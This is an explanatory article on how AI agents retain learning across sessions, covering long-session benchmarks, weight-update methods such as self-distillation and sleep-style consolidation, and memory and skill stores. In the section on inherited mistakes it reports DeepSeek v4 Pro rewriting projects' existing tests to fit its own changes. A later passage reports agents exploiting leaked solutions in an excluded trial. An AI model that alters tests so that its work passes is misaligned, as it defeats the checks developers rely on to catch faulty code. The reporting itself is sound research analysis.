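Anthropic's Opus 4.6 lost 1.7 points on average and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 0.3, and none of their individual changes is clearly different from zero. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points on average. Two of its three losses exceed the margin of error, while its loss on the GAIA2 action tasks does not. The three models had scored almost the same on SWE-Bench Pro in fresh sessions, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the difference.

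Models were generally less reliable in the long sessions, which the averages do not show. GPT-5.4 solved 44.5 per cent of the programming tasks on all three attempts when it started fresh, but only 36.9 per cent in the long sessions. The share of tasks solved on all three attempts fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set. The share solved at least once barely changed, so the session history mostly made models less consistent on tasks they could still solve.

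### Saved effort and inherited mistakes

In the long sessions, all three models produced 20 to 60 per cent fewer output tokens per task, and on the programming tasks they looked at 24 to 32 per cent fewer files. On GAIA2 the drop began with the second task, long before the context window was close to full, so a lack of space cannot explain it. More likely, the agents no longer had to look up information that was already in their context. The saving in money may be smaller, because each request in a long session includes a longer history for the model to read.

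Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost little or no average accuracy on the programming tasks when they skipped the exploration. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut its output the most, by 60 per cent, and tended to make broad changes early. It edited the projects' existing tests 542 times in the long sessions, compared with 56 times when it started fresh. Those tests are there to catch faulty changes, and Froger and colleagues report that DeepSeek rewrote them to fit its own changes.

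On GAIA2, the agents also began writing small programs to process their data, without being told to, and these stayed on disk for later tasks. In one series, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped after 130. The agent reused the script in later tasks with the same limit. A script like this gives correct answers until the address book exceeds the limit, then omits the remaining contacts without warning.

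In the long sessions, the researchers found 1,574 task runs in which a script fetched records page by page. Runs succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time when the script had a fixed stopping point and 86.7 per cent when it checked that it had every record. The figures pool different models and tasks, so part of the gap may come from weaker models writing more of the scripts with fixed stopping points. But a fixed stopping point could also cause failures itself, because the script may stop before it has fetched every record.

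### Larger and smaller windows

Every model did worse when Froger and colleagues repeated the programming sessions with a context window of 1 million tokens instead of 200,000. Some histories grew to about 900,000 tokens, and the larger window let the models keep almost everything instead of losing it to compaction. Compared with fresh sessions, GPT-5.4 was 4.3 points down, Opus 4.6 was 7.1 down and DeepSeek v4 Pro was 15.1 down. Losing information in summaries therefore can't be the main cause of the decline.

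Shrinking the context window to 32,000 tokens lowered GAIA2 scores in fresh sessions by 2 to 12 points, because even a single task could overflow it. But on tasks that involved finding information, Opus 4.6 scored 88.4 per cent with a history and 82.8 per cent without one. This is the study's clearest case of a history raising a score, and it brought the model back to about its fresh-session score with the larger window. The other two models showed no such benefit.

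The study also has some evidence that models save fewer output tokens after losing part of the history. In the programming sessions with the 200,000-token window, the harness repeatedly compacted the context into summaries. In the two tasks before a compaction, Opus 4.6 used 50 per cent of the output tokens it needed when starting fresh. In the two tasks after, it used 60 per cent. The figure rose from 78 to 94 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 29 to 46 per cent for DeepSeek v4 Pro. Some of the saving had evidently depended on details that the summaries left out. Success rates did not change measurably.

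Froger and colleagues did not test a restart, which would also remove the summary. They compared agents that had a history with agents that never had one, but a test of persistence needs agents that had a history and then lost their context. Their comparison also cannot separate the effect of context from that of stored files, because the long sessions kept both and the fresh sessions began with neither. If a restart left the agent's files in place, the contacts script would still be there, with its limit.

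The same gap affects an incident from an early trial, which the researchers excluded from their results. A configuration error left the correct solutions in the hidden history of the software projects. Agents in long sessions found them during the first tasks, and by the third task they succeeded every time. Agents in fresh sessions never used the trick. Froger and colleagues attribute this to the resets, which erased whatever each agent had found. They are probably right, but an agent that had saved a note about the trick could have kept it through a restart that preserved its files.

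### Training on series of tasks

Since neither a larger nor a smaller window solved the problem, Froger and colleagues tried training a model to work with a session history. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. This kind of training usually gives an agent one task at a time, starting from an empty context. In their method, Seq-RL, each training example began with a saved session of roughly 100,000 tokens, including earlier failures and summaries. The model, Muse Glimmer-30B, then attempted six more tasks in that session. It did this eight times, each time starting from the same saved session.

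The reward for each task depended partly on the ones that followed:

$$R_i = 0.85\,r_i + 0.15\,\bar{r}_{\text{later}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score on task $i$, and $\bar{r}_{\text{later}}$ is the average score on the tasks that follow it in the sequence of six. For the last task, only its own score counts. An agent therefore earns less if it solves a task in a way that lowers its scores on later ones.

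The training tasks were all of the GAIA2 kind, so SWE-Bench Pro tested whether the benefit would extend to unfamiliar work. These are the success rates there, in per cent:

| | Fresh sessions | Long sessions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 45.8 | 25.6 | −20.2 |
| Trained on single tasks | 46.3 | 24.4 | −21.9 |
| Trained on single tasks after a long history | 47.6 | 41.3 | −6.3 |
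| Seq-RL | 48.0 | 42.0 | −6.0 |

Training on single tasks from an empty context did not help in long sessions. Seq-RL recovered most of the loss, and the model also went back to checking its work, with 2.7 rounds of testing per task compared with about 1.1 before. The third row shows that most of the improvement in accuracy came from practising with a long history in the context. Training on six tasks in a row added little accuracy, but it reduced output by 21 to 41 per cent across the three sets of tasks compared with training on single tasks after a long history. The researchers tried the method on only one model, which struggled much more in long sessions than the three larger models did, so the method may help those less.

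Seq-RL changed the model's weights, so its better handling of long sessions would survive a restart.

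## Changes to the model's weights

A training run produces a new file of weights. Once a developer deploys that file, every later session starts from it, so the change survives a restart by default. But further training can undo the change, and some systems are designed to undo it after a single input.

### Three ways to train

Most training uses gradient descent. At each step, a program calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, a number that measures the model's error, and adjusts the weights accordingly:

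$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient and $\eta$ (eta) sets the step size. The main methods differ in the loss they use.

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to text it should have produced. A developer who wanted the model to write dates in the British format could collect 500 letters that do so correctly and train the model until it gave their tokens higher probabilities.

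Reinforcement learning needs scores rather than correct letters. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers the same request several times, and a program compares each answer's score $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how much the scores vary, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and answers with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If four letters score 1, 1, 0 and 0, $A_i$ is about +1 for the first two and about −1 for the others. If all four score 0, every $A_i$ is 0 and the model learns nothing from the attempts.

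Self-distillation turns in-context learning into a weight change. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The "teacher" has a task $x$ and a worked demonstration $c$ in its context, while the "student" has only the task. The student writes an answer $y$, and training brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}\right]$$

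Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the student's answers. This loss is a KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match.

Suppose a correction in the context raises the probability of a day-first date from 20 to 95 per cent. If only two formats are possible, the loss starts at $0.2 \ln(0.2/0.95) + 0.8 \ln(0.8/0.05) \approx 1.91$. It reaches zero when the student puts the day first 95 per cent of the time without the correction in its context. Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with the two sets of probabilities swapped in the formula.

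They tested the method on facts about natural disasters in 2025, which were too recent for the model's original training data. These are the percentages of questions that the model answered with every detail correct:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0 |
| Further training on the articles' text | 9 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 |
| Original model with the right article in its context | 91 |

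Self-distillation changed the weights so that the model answered nearly as well without the article as with it. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for fine-tuning. It needed about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and took about four times as long. The student also picked up some of the teacher's habits, and sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text" when it had no text. The method requires a model that is good at in-context learning, and with a model of 3 billion weights it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

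### Catastrophic forgetting

A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so a training step that reduces its errors on invoices can increase its errors on letters. If the training data contains only invoices, the loss does not reflect the added errors on letters. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, which *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes as losing proficiency on old tasks through learning new ones. Later training can therefore erase a weight change that has persisted through many restarts.

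Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three skills in turn: answering science questions, using software tools and clinical reasoning. With fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved on to the next, but with self-distillation the model kept the earlier skills while it gained new ones. They attribute this to the student training on its own answers, which keeps it closer to the original model. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) supports this with a programming task, where a model trained on its own answers forgot less than one fine-tuned on the teacher's. Neither method prevents forgetting altogether.

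### Measuring what later training does

To measure forgetting, researchers train a model in stages and test it on every task after each stage. The results form a forgetting matrix, in which $R_{i,j}$ is the score on task $j$ after stage $i$, and row 0 contains the scores from before the first stage. In the invented example below, a developer trains an office model on letters, then invoices, then meeting minutes. The scores are percentages.

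| | Letters | Invoices | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| After stage 1 (letters) | 80 | 36 | 51 |
| After stage 2 (invoices) | 68 | 75 | 54 |
| After stage 3 (minutes) | 60 | 65 | 85 |

Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change in earlier tasks between the end of their own stage and the end of all $N$ stages. Forward transfer (FWT) is the average change in later tasks before the model has trained on them:

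$$\text{BWT} = \frac{(R_{N,1} - R_{1,1}) + \dots + (R_{N,N-1} - R_{N-1,N-1})}{N-1}$$

$$\text{FWT} = \frac{(R_{1,2} - R_{0,2}) + \dots + (R_{N-1,N} - R_{0,N})}{N-1}$$

In the example, letters fell from 80 to 60 and invoices from 75 to 65, so

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{(60-80) + (65-75)}{2} = -15$$

Training on letters had already raised invoices from 30 to 36, and the first two stages together raised minutes from 50 to 54, so

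$$\text{FWT} = \frac{(36-30) + (54-50)}{2} = 5$$

The model forgot some of what it had learned, but it finished 20 points above its starting level on letters. BWT alone would not show that gain. A model that never learned anything would also get a BWT of zero, which looks perfect, so one has to read BWT alongside the scores at the end of each stage. Neither formula measures savings. A skill whose score has fallen back to its starting level might still be quicker to relearn, as Ebbinghaus's syllables were.

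### Eight methods and four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) used this kind of matrix to compare methods that change weights with methods that change text. Its main experiments tested eight methods on one open model, Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights.

| Method | What it changes | What the next stage starts with |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The prompt, by rewriting it and testing the new versions | The best prompt |
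| ACE | A playbook of written advice | The playbook |
| SFT | All the weights, by supervised fine-tuning | The new weights |
| SDFT | All the weights, by self-distillation | The new weights |
| GRPO | All the weights, by reinforcement learning | The new weights |
| SDPO | All the weights, using pairs of better and worse answers | The new weights |
| Cartridges | A small trained block of numbers that stands in for text in the context | The original weights and a new block |
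| In-place TTT | Some of the weights, while the model processes an input | Weights without the changes made for single inputs |

The researchers adapted SDFT and SDPO, so the results may not hold for the original versions. Their SDFT used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which pulls the student towards what it already does. Their SDPO learned from pairs of answers, whereas *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a method in which the teacher gets feedback such as error messages.

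The model trained on using software tools, then on financial questions, then on biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA, which changed the prompt but not the weights, improved by almost 40 per cent during the finance stage. It lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage because it rewrote the prompt to suit biology, so a system can "forget" even when all its learning is in text. Someone who had kept the finance prompt could have loaded it again, just as a developer can go back to an old file of weights.

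SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting level on all three tasks. Cartridges and In-place TTT mostly stayed flat or declined. Each task required its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the apparent forgetting may have come from using the wrong format rather than from losing knowledge. The tests were small, with 50 questions on tools, 128 on finance and 68 on biology.

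In the second experiment, the model had to learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026, without losing facts that had stayed the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, GEPA scored highest on changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GEPA may have had an advantage because it selected prompts using a validation set that contained changed facts. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the original model on changed facts and gained the most, 6.2 points, in the second stage. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, which the researchers attributed to its attempt to reconcile new facts with the model's earlier beliefs.

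An appendix weakens that finding considerably. Many of the Wikipedia edits changed only the format or wording, and the scoring gave no credit for near misses, so the researchers kept only edits that changed facts and gave partial credit. SDFT then no longer lost unchanged facts, but SDFT and ordinary fine-tuning still did no better than the original model on changed facts. SDPO and GRPO both reached about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the original model.

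The damage to the model's knowledge of old facts therefore seems to have come largely from poor data, but the model still had difficulty learning new ones. That difficulty may be weak evidence about the methods. The paper lists 500 training facts and 50 test facts for each stage, and if no fact was in both sets, the model had little chance of learning the test answers.

**Gradual drift.** In the third experiment, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The original model was right about half the time. GRPO got worse, probably because share prices are noisy rewards and it reinforced lucky guesses. GEPA added general financial advice to its prompt and did worse on future years. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62 per cent, but by then only one future year remained,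 with 50 test reports. Random guessing would get at least 31 of the 50 right, about the same score, roughly 6 per cent of the time.

**Changes caused by the agent.** The last experiment tested only two of the methods. Agents worked through chains of tasks in a web application, with each task depending on the one before. In a copy of Gmail, for example, an agent would create a label, rename it and then apply it to an email. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from zero to 40 per cent on three-step chains and to 6.7 per cent on ten-step chains. An ACE playbook raised the success rate of a larger model, with 32 billion weights, from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent on three-step chains. The gain from fine-tuning is evidence that weights can carry experience between sessions, although that experience came from successful runs by larger models.

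The researchers conclude that different kinds of change need different kinds of update. That is plausible, but their ranking of methods is much less certain, because they tested only one small model with its reasoning mode switched off, and the four methods that retrained all its weights ran for only about 16 training steps per stage.

### A weight change that does not last

Test-time training is a hard case for anyone who treats "in the weights" and "permanent" as the same thing. In-place TTT adjusts some weights while the model processes an input, using a loss that it calculates from the input itself. It then discards those adjustments before the next input:

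$$\theta \;\rightarrow\; \theta + \Delta \;\rightarrow\; \theta$$

Where a change is stored is not enough to tell how long it will last. The change $\Delta$ can disappear within seconds, while a note about dates can stay on disk for years. Weight changes usually last because someone saves the new weights and the software loads them again. If a developer fine-tunes a model and then deletes the file, the change is lost.

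Test-time training temporarily changes the weights stored in the computer's memory, and a developer could choose to save the new values. This distinguishes it from context, even when the adjustment depends on a single input. Dherin and colleagues treated context as an implicit change to the weights, but that is only a way of describing the computation, and the stored weights stay the same.

In the eight-method comparison, In-place TTT averaged 46.9 per cent on the share-price task and showed no lasting improvement. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to the reset, but their version also had 50 slower training steps per stage, and the resulting weights did carry over. The reset can explain why the temporary adjustments had no lasting effect, but not why the slower training failed to help.

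### Training text and weights together

Fast-slow training is a way to put less into the weights in the first place. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, treat prompts as "fast weights", which are cheap to change, and the model's actual weights as slow ones. Their method alternates between the two:

1. GEPA tests prompts on the next batches of training problems. A second model, whose own weights stay frozen, suggests rewrites based on the attempts and the feedback on them. GEPA keeps four or eight prompts that work best on different problems.
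2. The main model takes six steps of reinforcement learning with those prompts. It attempts each problem equally often with each prompt, and the training compares the scores of all the attempts together.
3. The cycle starts again with the updated model.

Fast-slow training matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in a third of the training steps on two tasks, predicting the output of programs and checking facts against several sources. On mathematics, reinforcement learning alone needed about 1.4 times as many steps to reach that score. The researchers also estimated each method's ceiling by fitting curves to the scores and extending them past the end of training. Fast-slow training had the higher estimated ceiling on all three tasks, at 47.4 against 43.0 per cent on programs, 49.2 against 46.4 on mathematics and 25.0 against 17.3 on fact-checking.

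At equal scores, fast-slow training kept the model's outputs up to 70 per cent closer to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. The model also kept more of its plasticity, its ability to learn something new. When a model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning was then trained on fact-checking, its score fell to about zero and stayed there. A model that had started with fast-slow training learned fact-checking almost as well as one with no earlier training.

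In another test, a single run switched from fact-checking to programs and then to physics, with 200 steps on each. During the programs stage, reinforcement learning alone raised the score only from 18.5 to 21.1 per cent, while fast-slow training raised it to 39.8 per cent.

Some of this improvement is in the prompts rather than the weights. On fact-checking, the new weights and new prompts together scored 21.2 per cent, while the new weights with the old prompt scored 11.6 and the old weights with the new prompts scored 10.6. If a harness failed to load the new prompts after a restart, the score would fall by about half. On mathematics, almost all the gain was in the weights. Tiwari and colleagues also tried a simple way of distilling the prompts' effect into the weights, but its scores levelled off below those of fast-slow training.

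### Google's sleep framework

Google's sleep framework is designed to move what a model learned in context into its weights. It builds on *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), which compares current language models to patients who cannot form new long-term memories. These models have their context and what they learned in training, but no way to move information from the context into the weights. Unlike them, Molaison, a patient with this condition, kept his skill at mirror drawing from one day to the next.

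Their remedy is a model whose blocks of weights change at different rates. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they hold, while slow blocks keep it for longer. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, add periods in which the model takes in little or no new data and moves knowledge from a faster block to a slower one:

1. The system calculates the fast block's next update but does not apply it yet.
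2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block. It trains only these, so that the model with the update will behave like the model without it. Freezing the other weights protects older knowledge.
3. It applies the update and clears the small sets of weights that earlier sleep periods had added to the fast block.

The second step combines distillation with reinforcement learning. The enlarged model continues passages written by its earlier version and receives a reward for matching their meaning and wording.

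A second phase, "dreaming", trains the model on texts it writes itself. The system picks the most promising texts and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each. It rewards the model for texts that improve a copy's performance, so the model gets better at writing useful training material.

To test whether knowledge had reached the weights, Behrouz and colleagues asked questions about passages that were no longer in the context. These are the percentages of correct answers after training on one passage at a time and on 200 together:

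| | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL, an earlier method | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Full sleep framework | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the gain came from dreaming. The lead over SEAL, which also trains a model on text it wrote itself, was only two or three points. On abstract visual puzzles, the success rate was 80 per cent with sleep and 72.5 per cent with SEAL, but there were only eight test puzzles, and the researchers had left out puzzles that were unsolvable under standard conditions. On three mathematics competitions, sleep raised Qwen3-8B's scores from 73.8 to 79.2, from 68.1 to 69.0 and from 42.4 to 46.1 per cent.

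The clearest evidence about forgetting comes from tests on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that were not in the models' training data. Models that learned the two in turn from context alone lost most of their gains in translation quality. Models with sleep kept more of their gains, and the version with three stages of consolidation scored nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

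### Use in products

In January 2026, Shenfeld and colleagues wrote that current AI systems do not update their weights after deployment to gain skills or knowledge. *The sleep framework*, an October 2026 announcement from Google Research, says that deployed models "remain largely static". The published results for self-distillation, fast-slow training and sleep come from benchmarks, and do not show that any product updates its weights after each conversation.

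The word "dreaming" has a second meaning in Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), where it refers to a process that organises Claude's memory and corrects mistakes in it. Anthropic presents this as work on agent memory, and organising a memory store does not require changing the weights. Providers can also train later models on users' conversations, but that changes the weights at the next release rather than at the end of a session.

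## Stored notes and skills: written by the system or by people

Products rarely update a model's weights after a conversation, so an assistant carries mostly text into its next session. This text takes little effort to write, and a person can read, correct or delete it, but either the system or a person has to choose the words.

### One note, from writing to use

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory store that a language model keeps up to date. If the office assistant had used it on the afternoon of the three corrections, the note about dates would have gone through four steps.

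1. Writing: after each exchange, Mem0 gives a language model the user's message and the reply, ten earlier messages and a summary of the whole conversation. The model picks out facts that seem worth keeping, such as "User puts the day before the month".
2. Consolidating: Mem0 finds the ten stored notes closest in meaning to the new fact. The model then adds the fact, merges it into an old note, deletes a note that it contradicts, or changes nothing. The first correction would add a note about dates. The second and third should change nothing, because the store already has it.
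3. Retrieving: the next morning the user asks for a letter, and the system searches the store for the notes closest in meaning to the request.
4. Loading: the harness puts those notes into the context with the request.

In the notation $(\theta, s, c)$, the first two steps change $s$, and the last two copy part of it into $c$.

A model can make mistakes when it updates a note. Suppose that a month later the user is writing to a customer in Boston and tells the assistant to put the month first. If the model treats this as a contradiction and deletes the old note, the next British customer may get an American date. If it merges the two into "day first, except for American customers", both customers will get the right format. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a long survey with some original experiments, recommends storing where each note came from and when it applies,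 so that the system can use later evidence to narrow a note instead of deleting it.

A note like this one can be hard to retrieve. A request to write to Mrs Patel about a late delivery doesn't mention dates, so a search by meaning may return notes about Mrs Patel and late deliveries instead of the one about dates. As the store grows, more notes can outrank the relevant one. The survey calls this functional forgetting, because the note is intact but the system no longer finds it. The harness loads an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md every time, which avoids the problem, but a long file takes up room in every context.

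### Transcripts, facts and playbooks

The simplest store keeps every conversation whole and searches it when needed. Nobody has to guess in advance what will matter, but the system has more to search and read. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* tests this on LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations with questions about them. Letting the model read 2,048 tokens per question instead of 512 raised its score by 0.9 points when the store held one-eighth of the history, and by 3.8 points when it held all of it.

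Mem0 keeps short facts instead. Chhikara and colleagues, who built it, report that on LoCoMo it used over 90 per cent fewer tokens than giving the model the whole conversation, and cut the slowest response times by 91 per cent. They also report that it scored 26 per cent higher than OpenAI's memory feature, as judged by a second language model. The LoCoMo conversations average only about 26,000 tokens, which many models can take in at once, so the savings in time and money are better evidence for Mem0 than its accuracy.

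Stored notes can cover how to do a job as well as facts about a user. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes ACE, the playbook method from the comparison of eight methods. An ACE playbook is a list of short entries, such as a strategy or a common mistake, each with a count of how often it has helped or harmed. The same model fills three roles. As the Generator, it attempts a task and marks the entries that helped or misled it. As the Reflector, it works out lessons from the attempt. As the Curator, it turns those lessons into new entries, which ordinary code then merges into the list.

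Zhang and colleagues designed ACE this way because of a failure in an earlier system, where a model rewrote all its notes after every task. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long, and accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step the model compressed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it had scored with no notes at all. An ACE update changes only a few entries, so a bad update leaves the rest intact.

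On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, ACE raised the average score of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4 to 59.4 per cent. The score still reached 57.2 per cent when the Reflector had no access to correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code had worked. Other tasks lack this signal. On one that involves labelling items in company financial filings, ACE lowered accuracy from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent when it updated its playbook without correct answers, probably because it recorded wrong lessons along with right ones.

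Zhang and colleagues describe a step that removes duplicate entries, but the published code only adds entries and does no effective pruning, according to *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), which ran ACE on several other tasks. That study limited the playbook to 100 entries so that it would not fill the context.

### Memory in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has both notes that users ask for and notes that it gathers itself. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes a setting for each. Saved memories are details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, such as a name or a diet. The other setting lets ChatGPT also draw on past chats, but it does not remember every detail of them, so OpenAI recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind.

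ChatGPT has used past chats since April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Before that, it wrote memories only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI admits that this could feel like talking to someone who had taken a few notes and forgotten everything else. The notes also became outdated, as a note about a July trip would by August. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" now goes through the chat history and selects what to keep. Anthropic uses the same word for organising Claude's memory.

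A fact about a ChatGPT user may be in several places, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact to check the memory summary, saved memories, chats, files and connected apps. The fact may also reach the model's weights. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* explains that the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on.

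### Keeping a note, recalling it and doing better

A tester could check in three ways whether the note about dates works. They could open the file to see whether the note is in the store. They could test whether the assistant recalls it, for example by asking "How do I like my dates?" in a new session. They could also test whether the assistant gets more dates right than it does with an empty store. An assistant could pass the first two checks and fail the third if it recites the rule when asked but doesn't follow it in a letter.

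*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* divides the path into more steps: preserving a record, accessing it, using it and benefiting from it. Its authors suggest that the least reliable step limits the result, so improving an earlier step may not help. For example, a bigger store preserves more notes but can make the right one harder to find. They measure the benefit by comparing a system that keeps its memory with one that has been reset, much as Froger and colleagues measured the gain in long sessions.

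Published figures often measure recall or use instead. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own results, in which factual recall rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent. These results compare ChatGPT's memory in one year with its memory in the next, rather than ChatGPT with and without memory.

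In *MemoryBench*, Ai, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory systems get better at tasks when users comment on the systems' answers. They took tasks such as answering legal questions, writing stories and proposing research ideas from 11 existing datasets. They used four-fifths of the tasks for practice, with a language model playing a user who said what was wrong with each answer. The systems stored these comments and then attempted the remaining tasks.

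In one comparison of three memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, none consistently did better than a plain search of the saved material. On the LoCoMo questions alone, the memory systems beat a keyword search, which is consistent with the good results their makers reported. But on tasks with a short request and a long answer, the model with no memory did better than all three.

Ai and colleagues argue that this is because these systems were built to find facts in long texts, and Mem0 and MemoryOS treat everything they receive as a fact. A comment such as "your summary left out the ruling" is a lesson about how to work, and storing it as a fact about the past doesn't improve the next summary. Their main results come from simulated users and one small model, Qwen3-8B, and Mem0 was too slow to finish some of the tests. Stronger models may make better use of the same comments.

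A memory can also make a system worse. In an experiment in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, Mem0 answered the same 50 questions about research ideas at several points as it stored more practice dialogues. It scored 7.1 points above a system with an empty store after 64 dialogues, but 10.4 points below it after 128 and 13.9 points below it after 256. The store stopped growing at 3,858 tokens, under its limit of 8,192, so it had not run out of room. Consolidating the notes regularly cut the store to about 1,800 tokens, but Mem0 still finished below the system with an empty store.

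The early benefit may have been chance. The researchers repeated the runs with a higher limit, which made no practical difference because the store never reached the lower limit. Averaged over both sets of runs, the gains were +3.2, −10.4 and −11.6 points, so the second set was slightly below zero after 64 dialogues. But the later losses appeared in both sets. These results come from one dataset and one version of Mem0, so they are not evidence that Mem0 usually does harm, but they are a good reason to measure the benefit more than once as a store grows.

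### Skills that people write

People can also write the text. A skill is a folder containing an instruction file, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts, templates or worked examples. The agent sees the skill's name and a short description, then decides whether to open the rest. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million published skills and tested how much a good one helps.

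The current version of the benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Most would take a human specialist one to four hours. Each agent attempted every task three times without skills and three times with skills that people had selected for that task, and a fixed program checked the results. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and every combination improved.

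For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills. The table shows pass rates in per cent, with the difference from the pass rate without skills in brackets.

| | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills people curated | 61.2 (+18.2) | 66.5 (+19.7) | 60.8 (+24.8) |
| No skills | 43.0 | 46.8 | 36.0 |
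| Skills the agent wrote | 34.9 (−8.1) | 35.5 (−11.3) | 24.5 (−11.5) |

One task shows where the large gains come from. Agents had to find which river stations in a set of American records had flooded. Without skills, they passed 1.9 per cent of the time, and many improvised statistics. The curated skills named the US Geological Survey's method and the exact functions to call, which raised the pass rate to 68.5 per cent.

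Li and colleagues did not allow skills that contained the answer to a specific task, and they checked for leaks such as file names or expected outputs. But Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that the skills fit the tasks too closely. They use this same flood task as an example, and say its three skills together almost spell out the solution. The choice of tasks also favours skills, because the reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The 16.6-point average is therefore an estimate for jobs where written expertise helps, and the effect on everyday work may be much smaller.

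Even on these tasks, more text did not always help. Tasks with up to three skills improved by 18 or 19 points, but those with four or more improved by only 10. Thirteen tasks got worse with skills, sometimes because a skill prescribed an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked. Zhang and colleagues argue that models do better with long, detailed playbooks than with short summaries. Both can be true if detail helps only when it is relevant. The longest skills in SkillsBench added almost nothing, but they belonged to only five tasks.

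### Skills that agents write

The poor results for self-written skills don't show whether agents can learn from experience, because the agents wrote the skills without having attempted the task. In a first session, an agent read the task and wrote skills for it, under instructions not to solve it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs to find out what had gone wrong. With Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 of the 12 runs they examined showed no sign that the second agent had noticed the skills. In Claude Code, both sessions took place within one run, and in one case writing the skills used up the run before the second agent had produced anything. Other skills contained mistakes presented as fact. One gave a 3D scan's units as millimetres, and the agents that used it got a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The maintainers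 later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, which weakens this example.

In *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 attempt office tasks without skills, then had the same model read up to 50 records of those attempts and write a skill. They tested the skills on tasks that were not in the records. The tasks came from ThinkingBox-Bench, which consists of support requests such as a hotel booking or an IT problem, and APEX-Agents, which consists of longer jobs in banking, law and consulting.

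They tried skills that list steps and skills that describe the records, rules and possible states involved. They also varied what the skill's writer could read. The table gives the change in pass rate, in percentage points, from the rate without skills, which was 48.9 per cent on ThinkingBox-Bench and 26.6 per cent on APEX-Agents. An asterisk means the 95 per cent interval excludes zero.

| What the writer read | ThinkingBox, steps | ThinkingBox, description | APEX, steps | APEX, description |
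|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | +2.4* | −0.5 | +1.1 | +1.6* |
| Successes and failures, labelled | +3.8* | +2.9* | +0.4 | +1.5* |
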